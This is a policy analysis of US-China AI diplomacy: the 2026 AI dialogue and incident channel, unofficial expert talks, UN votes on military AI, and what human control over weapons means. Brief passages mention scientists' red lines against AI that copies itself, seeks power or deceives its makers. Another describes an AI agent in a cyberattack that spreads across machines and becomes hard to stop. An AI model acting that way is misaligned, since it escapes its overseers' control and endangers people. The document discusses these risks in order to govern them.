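The session finally took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The agenda included tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the trade truce. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reproduces a Xinhua report that mentions AI only in its last sentence.

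Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The quoted phrase matters because the foreign ministry had already called Geneva the first meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue. The commerce ministry did not say what the officials discussed, but Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel for AI incidents.

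Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September and approved both the dialogue and the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the list of results from China's State Council, its cabinet. The passages are nearly identical, but not quite:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
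| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Only the White House says Xi agreed to use the new term.

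The dates could have caused a disagreement, because a meeting in October would have kept the American promise but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests both governments counted New York as the first.

Neither text names the officials who would attend or gives an agenda beyond "risks and benefits". But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the calmer relationship more durable. That depends on whether working-level officials meet.

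### Shenzhen and the missing November session

The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi promoted AI cooperation on the eve of the meeting. In their opening remarks, Xi spoke of finding the right way for two major countries to get along, and Trump spoke of Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers.

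Trump told NBC News afterwards that he and Xi both thought some guardrails for AI, at least at a minimal level, would be a good thing. According to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish account of the interview, he was asked what the minimum was and answered that they had not gone into definitions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents the leaders' shared view as an agreement to establish guardrails, but Trump's answers to NBC support only a weaker claim.

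On the same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He also warned of harm to innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026) and wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026).

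Trump's two statements are compatible, because a president can reject worldwide rules and still accept a small understanding with one rival, and "minimal" is much weaker than "robust". But Trump has not defined the guardrails, so nobody can check whether his government is keeping to them. Xi's call for coordination was just as general. In July he had named some tools, including laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but he was addressing all countries and did not propose a US-China text.

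After returning to Washington, Bessent gave a firmer account, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

News coverage of the summit mentions no separate November session of the AI dialogue. The presidents' meeting may have been meant to serve as that session. In September, Prokerala, citing the South Korean agency Yonhap, had suggested that the "next exchange" referred to Shenzhen. But ABC News had described a dialogue specifically about AI, and a one-hour meeting that also covered Iran, energy and farm exports hardly fits that description.

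It is also possible that officials met without announcing it. However, according to Ng, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first session, a video call about tariffs, on 13 November. The ministry would probably have announced an AI session too, especially one that both governments had promised. Most likely, officials missed the date or let the presidents' conversation stand in for the session.

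Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. That deadline could draw their attention away from AI.

### Should trade officials lead?

Treasury Secretary Bessent took charge of the AI talks largely because he was already running the trade talks. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department had led for the United States, and the foreign ministry for China. Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier now lead the talks, and China's commerce ministry announces the results.

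One advantage is that He Lifeng and Bessent are both senior enough to take a proposal to their presidents. He Lifeng is a member of the Chinese government's top leadership and Bessent is close to Trump, whereas Yang Tao headed a ministry department. They also meet often. The New York session was part of an eighth round, while the Geneva group met only once. Bessent also has a direct interest in the subject. He became one of the main supporters of government reviews after American bank executives told him how exposed their banks were to models like Mythos.

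Few people at the Treasury work on advanced AI. The Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. It calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who can test a model are usually not the ones who can make decisions.

CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing advanced models, but it has no power over their release, and its position is weak. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so it would be useful in any discussion of weapons. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about AI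 and hacking, but few governments would open a safety dialogue by sending an intelligence agency.

China also has no agency clearly in charge of judging the dangers of advanced models. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, science ministry and security services share responsibility for AI policy. Before the talks began, there were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee. Cai outranks He Lifeng but would not have brought more technical knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each side pair senior officials with experts, which is sensible whichever ministry leads.

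The more serious objection is that when trade negotiators discuss tariffs, chips and AI safety together, they can start demanding concessions in exchange for safety measures. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, wants Washington to go in with "clear-eyed expectations". *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and gets concessions that Washington later regrets, as some Americans now think happened when China joined the World Trade Organization.

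Chips would still come up if AI moved back to the diplomats. Diplomats led the Geneva talks, and the Chinese side raised chips there. Bessent would also find it hard to trade away chip controls, because the Commerce Department writes them, and he had publicly acknowledged differences with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, before playing them down in November. He also said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. Looser controls might therefore be worth less to Beijing than American sceptics fear, although Chinese companies would still like better chips than the H200.

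So far the link with trade has not stopped the presidents from discussing AI, even in the week of the new chip rule. Working-level talks are more fragile. The Geneva channel ended when the US presidency changed hands, and the new channel could end if the tariff truce does. A dispute in January over rare earths, which has nothing to do with AI, might then leave the two governments without a regular meeting on AI.

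The trade channel was probably the quickest way to restart the talks, but it is a poor place to keep all of them. Bessent and He could keep political control and give the technical work to a standing group from CAISI, the Energy Department and their Chinese counterparts, with its own meeting schedule. The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement like this to emerge over one or two years, starting with talks on cyberattacks and biological misuse.

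### Where the militaries fit in

The two Geneva readouts and the accounts of the New York session name no defence officials. China's foreign ministry has an arms control department that handles some AI questions, but China sent the ministry's North America department to Geneva instead. Presidents have dealt with military AI themselves, first in Lima and then, according to Bessent, in Shenzhen.

The armed forces talk through separate channels. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries and communicating better during them, according to a one-page statement from China's foreign ministry that contained little more detail. The memorandum and the AI incident channel appeared in the same set of results, but neither government has explained how they would work together.

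There is a good argument for keeping military and civilian AI talks separate. Military contacts are often the first that Beijing suspends in a quarrel over Taiwan, as it did in 2022, and a civilian AI channel might survive. American officials would also find it easier to discuss criminals' use of open-weight models than the software in their own missiles. Experts quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* consider talks on military AI the hardest of all, because trust is lowest and verification most difficult.

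This separation would be a problem in an accident like the one imagined in the Taiwan Strait. US Treasury officials could not explain what the uncrewed vessel's software had detected, and Chinese trade officials could not tell the navy to wait. Military officers could do these things, but none have been publicly reported as taking part in the AI dialogue. They could discuss such accidents under the crisis memorandum if its text covers weapons that use AI, but in September the two governments had only agreed to sign one.

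## Unofficial talks and multilateral forums

Retired American officials and Chinese experts have role-played accidents like the one in the Taiwan Strait scenario, though they could not speak for their governments. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm causes an invented country's weapon to hit another country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The players then ask whether anyone would accept that explanation. A former senior American official who took part told DefenseScoop that between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side" (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024).

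The former official calls this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles. The group then drafted standards for testing military AI, including how a country should investigate an accident and keep the weapon out of service until engineers have fixed it. Neither country would let the other's investigators in, so each would need some reason to trust the other's procedure.

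### What unofficial talks can and cannot do

In unofficial talks, an expert can suggest wording that might seem like a concession if it came from a diplomat, and both governments can ignore it if the other side dislikes it. R. David Edelman told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" over the results of such talks. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions and rely on outsiders to work through the details.

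Experts can also find out where the two sides use the same word differently. John Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. In papers for the UN, China has used the term only for weapons that have all of several features, including that nobody can stop them after launch. The American definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A Chinese promise to ban autonomous weapons would therefore not cover most of the weapons Americans mean by the term.

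Unofficial contacts can also continue when official ones lapse. Between October 2019 and June 2026, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security, while the US and Chinese governments held one.

Experts can spend years explaining a disagreement to each other without resolving it. *Taking Stock* (Roberts) describes semi-official talks on nuclear policy that took place once or twice a year from 2004 to 2019. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro 2022) reports that Chinese experts resisted American calls for official talks and more openness, arguing that secrecy protects a small arsenal. The two governments held an official round of talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing suspended the process in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

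Kyle Chan of Brookings says in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China". Without that approval, a Chinese expert who agrees with an American may be unable to act on their shared view.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings staff proposed the Brookings-Tsinghua talks to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, later led the American team. The Chinese team includes Xiao Qian and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai. The meetings take place in third countries, but moved online during the pandemic. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for them.

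Early on, the US and Chinese teams each wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, one of the founders of the talks, explains the reason in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). If each country thinks the other does not understand the dangers, people who want to rush can argue that caution is pointless. The two-state race model supports this reasoning. However, the memos could only show what a few experts believed, and those experts do not decide how fast an army adopts AI.

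The teams also wrote glossaries, publishing separate definitions so that readers could compare them, though China Daily calls the result a "shared glossary". The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has been expanded twice since publication. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

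One American entry shows why comparing definitions is useful. It defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using force. This definition omits the incentive to build more weapons, a large part of the nuclear dispute between the two countries. The American team also warns that none of its definitions is official, so a Chinese officer could not rely on them to predict what the Pentagon would do.

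Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the group's crisis scenarios so that players could not tell which country had suffered the accident. That made it harder for them to recite their governments' positions. At later meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides sometimes took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider says their choices revealed what each feared most.

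Xiao says new sanctions made the meetings harder and that tension between the governments limited what the group achieved. Schneider pointed out in January 2025 that the American government had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

### Did experts prepare the nuclear statement?

The dialogue's most important success may be the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl said the experts had agreed on this aim in their talks and were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it.

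The public evidence that the experts influenced the official talks consists of timing, their access to officials, and participants' own accounts. The best evidence would be a Chinese official's account of how the experts' work changed Beijing's position. A draft that the experts passed to the negotiators would also help, especially if its wording survived, but neither is public.

The timing is consistent with the unofficial talks having influenced the statement. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported in April 2024, seven months before the statement, that the two teams agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said this before the presidents met.

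Experts also had access to officials. In the talks that DefenseScoop describes, which may be a separate series, the American team met Pentagon staff before a session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. An anonymous participant thinks AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without unofficial talks. The participant has an interest in making that claim, though few other people would know.

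The main difficulty with crediting the experts is that Beijing could have got the idea elsewhere. The United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China would have known what Washington wanted even if the experts had never met. The experts may still have helped persuade Beijing that the request was not a trap, since the Chinese team could report what it had heard over five years, but nobody has shown that they did.

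### The scientists' red lines

Computer scientists have their own unofficial forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its founders include Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The scientists worry more about losing control of AI than about weapons. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

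In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power in ways people have not authorised, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about any of these abilities. In Venice that September, participants called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

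Six months after the Beijing meeting, Chinese regulators warned about AI that copies itself and seeks power. The warning's similarity to the meeting's red lines may reflect the meeting's influence, but both ideas were common in the research literature by then. The red lines are more specific than anything the two governments have agreed on. They are also easier to sign than a government agreement, because the professors who endorse them do not have to enforce them.

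### Voluntary rules for military AI

Larger groups of governments have also tried to write rules for military AI. In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI. States that endorse it agree to review the legality of their weapons, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The first version also included a call for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before the final text in November 2023.

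The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, backed a more detailed "blueprint". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States did.

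China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over nuclear weapons, two months before Xi accepted a similar principle with Biden. Beijing may have preferred to make the promise as America's equal instead of joining a text that American allies had written. The blueprint was also broader, covering every action critical to informing a nuclear decision, which would include warning and assessment, while the presidents mentioned only the decision itself.

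### Votes at the United Nations

At the UN, the American position changed much more than the Chinese one. In 2024 the United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on military AI, which Russia and North Korea opposed. In November 2025 it voted against a similar resolution, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution mainly asked countries to study the subject and meet for three days.

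| Resolution | For | Against | Countries voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command and control, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Members of a scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |
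| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. It was the most divisive of the four, with 44 abstentions. The opponents named by the United Nations include the United States, Britain and France, which had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

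Their votes do not necessarily break that promise. The resolution, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), calls for human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. A government could accept human control over the order to fire and still oppose General Assembly rules for the whole system. The resolution also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

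The United States did not attend the three-day meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none of them. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. Most participants wanted to keep talking, but discussing AI targeting has limited practical value without the United States, which runs Maven.

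### Autonomous weapons and the veto

The oldest of these efforts concerns autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols restricting particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

In October 2026 Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations on AI weapons in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft by 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The General Assembly's disarmament committee then voted 163 to 5 for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move on to negotiations.

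The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Russia delayed the start with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference eventually gave a group of government experts two years to draft an "instrument", and the members will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one.

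The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Switzerland is partly right, because the experts can now write specific rules, and a finished text is harder to dismiss than a proposal to draft one. But the United States and Russia have conceded nothing, since either can insist in 2028 that the rules remain voluntary.

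Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, where no state could veto it, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, though the United States hardly used landmines for decades afterwards. Public disapproval can therefore restrain a country that has not signed. Such disapproval would probably have less effect on the use of AI-guided drones, which the war in Ukraine has made far more valuable to armies than landmines were in the 1990s.

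China did not vote against the October resolution, but that is weak evidence that it supports a treaty. It abstained on the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, and its definition of these weapons is so narrow that it would exempt most of them. It also has little need to block a treaty while the United States and Russia are doing so.

### Civilian rules and China's alternative

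In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body covers military uses, but the United States still objected strongly to the panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

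Some delegates in Geneva want to create an agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Edelman cautions that international organisations may be even slower than governments, and that meetings between governments usually exclude the companies that build the most advanced AI.

China has built its own forums. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports a role for the UN and every country's equal right to develop AI. It opposes "technological monopolies", by which Beijing largely means American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

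These forums give developing countries a say they would not get in talks between Washington and Beijing. They also help China find customers for its AI models and allies against export controls, and China may be pursuing both aims. But China, too, has avoided detailed commitments on military AI, and a cooperation organisation based in Shanghai is unlikely to press the PLA to make them.

### Why governments choose different forums

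The United States prefers forums where its lead in AI gives it influence to the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Under Biden it wrote voluntary rules and gathered supporters for them, while under Trump it has mostly refused to join multilateral efforts. Both presidents have been willing to talk to China directly because it is the only other country whose models are close to America's.

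China does better in the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes and resolutions are not binding. It can support the principle, let the United States vote against it, and change little at home. China also values direct talks with Washington, where it appears as an equal.

Russia has much less influence over civilian AI because it has no leading AI company. The organisers did not invite it to the REAIM summits in The Hague and Seoul. But Russia can block any decision under the weapons convention, so it has good reason to keep discussion of autonomous weapons there. Moscow argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests. Its army increasingly depends on AI-guided drones in Ukraine, which makes new limits even less attractive.

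The United States, China and Russia, along with Britain and France, are the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests that Washington and Beijing ask the other three to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Britain and France already have, so the effort would mainly concern Russia. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommends looking for narrower limits.

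American and Chinese experts have discussed a related idea in unofficial talks on preventing nuclear accidents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2026) proposes that the two countries, or all five powers, issue a short joint statement on such safeguards. It also wants to raise the talks to "Track 1.5", in which officials join the experts. No five-power statement on AI is publicly known.

NTI's model is the five powers' declaration of January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Its brevity made it easy for rivals to accept, and a sentence about human control could be just as short. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after signing the declaration, and its leaders have repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons since.

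## Human control over military decisions

In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents promised that humans would control nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy for rivals to accept, partly because it does not define control. Xi has since made a broader remark about AI, and Bessent has described an agreement on military operations that goes well beyond nuclear weapons.

### What each government has said

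| Meeting | Wording | Scope | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | "AI must be kept under human control" | AI in general | China, as a remark by Xi |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large military operations | The United States, through Bessent |

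The Lima statement is the narrowest of these and the best established. Lonergan thinks the September remark echoes it, but the remark has a different subject despite the similar wording. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the September talks, Xi speaks of human control between calling for joint efforts against the misuse of AI and saying that AI should serve human progress. He does not mention weapons. A government could keep AI under control in this sense and still build autonomous weapons, as long as the weapons did what it wanted. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party, so "control" may partly mean political control.

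Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in a CNBC interview on 20 November, and his wording varied. According to AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would include the choice of a single target. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the last version, software could choose every target in an air campaign that a general had approved.

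Beijing has not publicly confirmed any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes Xi's call for coordination on AI safety and human control but does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese version lists the remark among Xi's own points, along with Taiwan and trade. The agreement it reports between the two sides is an action plan for their relationship. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", again with no mention of weapons.

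A week after the summit, a reporter asked China's defence ministry whether it would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. The spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied in general terms that relations between the two armed forces were stable and that China was ready to carry out the presidents' "important consensus" (China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026). He did not say whether that consensus included military AI.

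The only evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is therefore the American account. Bessent may still be right, since readouts leave things out. The White House fact sheet in May, for example, omitted the AI dialogue. But Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's general remark about human control. The September agreement on an AI incident channel was much clearer because both governments published it within a day of each other, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts. Unless both governments publish the Shenzhen agreement too, Washington would find it hard to accuse China of breaking it.

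*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the promise would work in practice. To do so, they would first have to define human control.

### What control requires

Whether a person controls a use of force depends on who decides, what information they have, how much time they have, and how much power they have to refuse or stop it. Control can fail on any one of these points. An officer with an hour to study excellent video has little control if refusing an attack would end his career. The same is true of a president who has complete authority but whose only information is one line of text from a computer.

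Military writers usually describe control in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the system has started.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position, not how much that person understands. A supervisor on the loop with a clear display and ten minutes may have more control than an officer in the loop with a risk score and ten seconds. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, widens the gap between a person's position and their actual control.

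A weapon can also move from one category to another during a mission. If a drone picks its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off, the operator is on the loop. Once the enemy jams the radio link, the operator is out of the loop. Jamming is common in Ukraine, so operators there may lose the power to stop a weapon just when its autonomy is most needed.

### Five hard cases

Xi's September remark applies in principle to any military system that uses AI, but it is too general to establish what a government may do with such a system. The other two statements are clearer on this point.

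| Case | Lima statement | Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| A president has minutes to judge a warning produced by AI | Covers the decision but not the warning | Covers the decision but not the warning |
| An officer approves an AI-nominated target every 20 seconds | Does not apply | His first version applies, but a quick approval may satisfy it |
| A ship's defences fire automatically | Does not apply | Depends on which version he meant |
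| A system launches nuclear weapons if the leaders are dead | Rules it out if no person makes the final decision | Rules it out if no person is involved |
| An AI agent carries out a cyber operation | Does not apply | Applies only if the operation is military, and perhaps only if it is "major" |

#### The president and the warning

The Lima statement and Bessent's account both preserve the president's authority over nuclear strikes, but neither addresses the quality of the information the president relies on. A president's order to strike would satisfy both even if AI produced every fact behind it. A president who did not know that most alarms are false, even from an accurate system, might treat "attack detected" as near-certain. The Biden administration's 2022 promise was stronger because it also required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the decision.

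#### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, targeting software used in Israel's war in Gaza. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

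An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. If 10 per cent of those are wrong, 18 are mistakes, and checking that a target is male will catch few of them. Spending five minutes on each target would take 15 officers to keep the same pace. That is a serious burden for an army that bought the software to save staff, but 15 is far fewer than the 2,000 people in the American targeting cell of 2003.

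The officer is in the loop, and a human is "involved" in each decision. A useful rule would have to address the time and evidence behind each approval. A minimum time alone would achieve little, since an officer could wait five minutes and then give the same approval.

#### A ship under attack

The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire by itself. Chinese warships carry similar guns. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a crew that first detects it 25 kilometres away has about 25 seconds to respond. Neither navy is likely to accept a rule requiring an officer to approve each burst of fire.

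The captain exercises control earlier, by deciding when to turn on the automatic setting, and can also turn it off. How well this works depends on where the ship is. In the open ocean, almost anything that flies towards a warship at that speed is a missile, but near a busy airport or a friendly fleet, the same setting could kill civilians or friendly forces.

Bessent's first version, in which humans are involved in "any" military decision, would forbid automatic fire unless turning the system on counts as involvement. His later versions would allow it, because shooting down one missile is not a major operation. The later versions make more sense as policy, but they require the two governments to agree on what "major" means. Planners in Washington and Beijing might disagree, for example, about whether sinking a patrol ship with six sailors aboard is major.

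#### When the leaders are dead

The Soviet Perimeter system was probably less automatic than its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests. By most accounts, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, but a few officers in a deep bunker would then have decided whether to launch. If so, it was compatible with the later Lima statement, but only because the officers would have made the decision.

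A government could object that its leaders made the decision themselves when they turned the system on. The same argument justifies the ship's gun, so a ban on automatic launch needs a reason to treat the two differently, and the reason is that someone can still stop the gun. A captain who sees an airliner on the screen can turn it off, but leaders who turn on an automatic launch system and then die in an earthquake cannot stop it from launching, even though there was no attack. The British prime minister's letter also records a decision in advance, but a submarine commander has to read it and act on it.

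#### An AI agent in a network

The statements fit cyber operations worst. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. That much human input would meet any requirement that a human be "involved". A government could also say that spying is not a military action.

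The users of such an agent set its goal and may approve a few steps, but the agent chooses its own route. It might enter a computer that also serves a nuclear warning system, even though no one chose to attack nuclear forces. It could also be hard to stop if it had spread to many machines or lost contact with its operators. The Lima statement would not apply, because breaking into a warning system is not a decision to use nuclear weapons. A list of forbidden targets would help more here than a rule about human involvement.

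### American and Chinese rules on autonomous weapons

Each country's own rules or definitions are more detailed than anything the two have agreed on. The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

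The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. A commander can exercise "appropriate" judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive's requirements are mostly procedural. Developers must test the weapon realistically, lawyers must review it, and senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the attack or request operator input.

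The directive exempts automatic defences for crewed ships and bases, such as the Phalanx gun, from the special approval. It does not cover autonomous cyber tools. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior officials' review when the military need is urgent.

The directive is department policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change. The January 2026 strategy may have weakened the directive without changing its text. As the strategy is worded, the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory rules would cover much of the directive.

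China has set out its position in papers submitted to the United Nations. In its December 2021 paper on military AI, it called on states, especially the major powers, to be prudent and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also said that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. On its face, this is stricter than the American directive, which accepts that an operator may not be able to recall every weapon.

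A Chinese paper of July 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has these five features:

- it is lethal;
- it works without human intervention throughout its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions or targets;
- it can learn by itself and develop beyond what people expected.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

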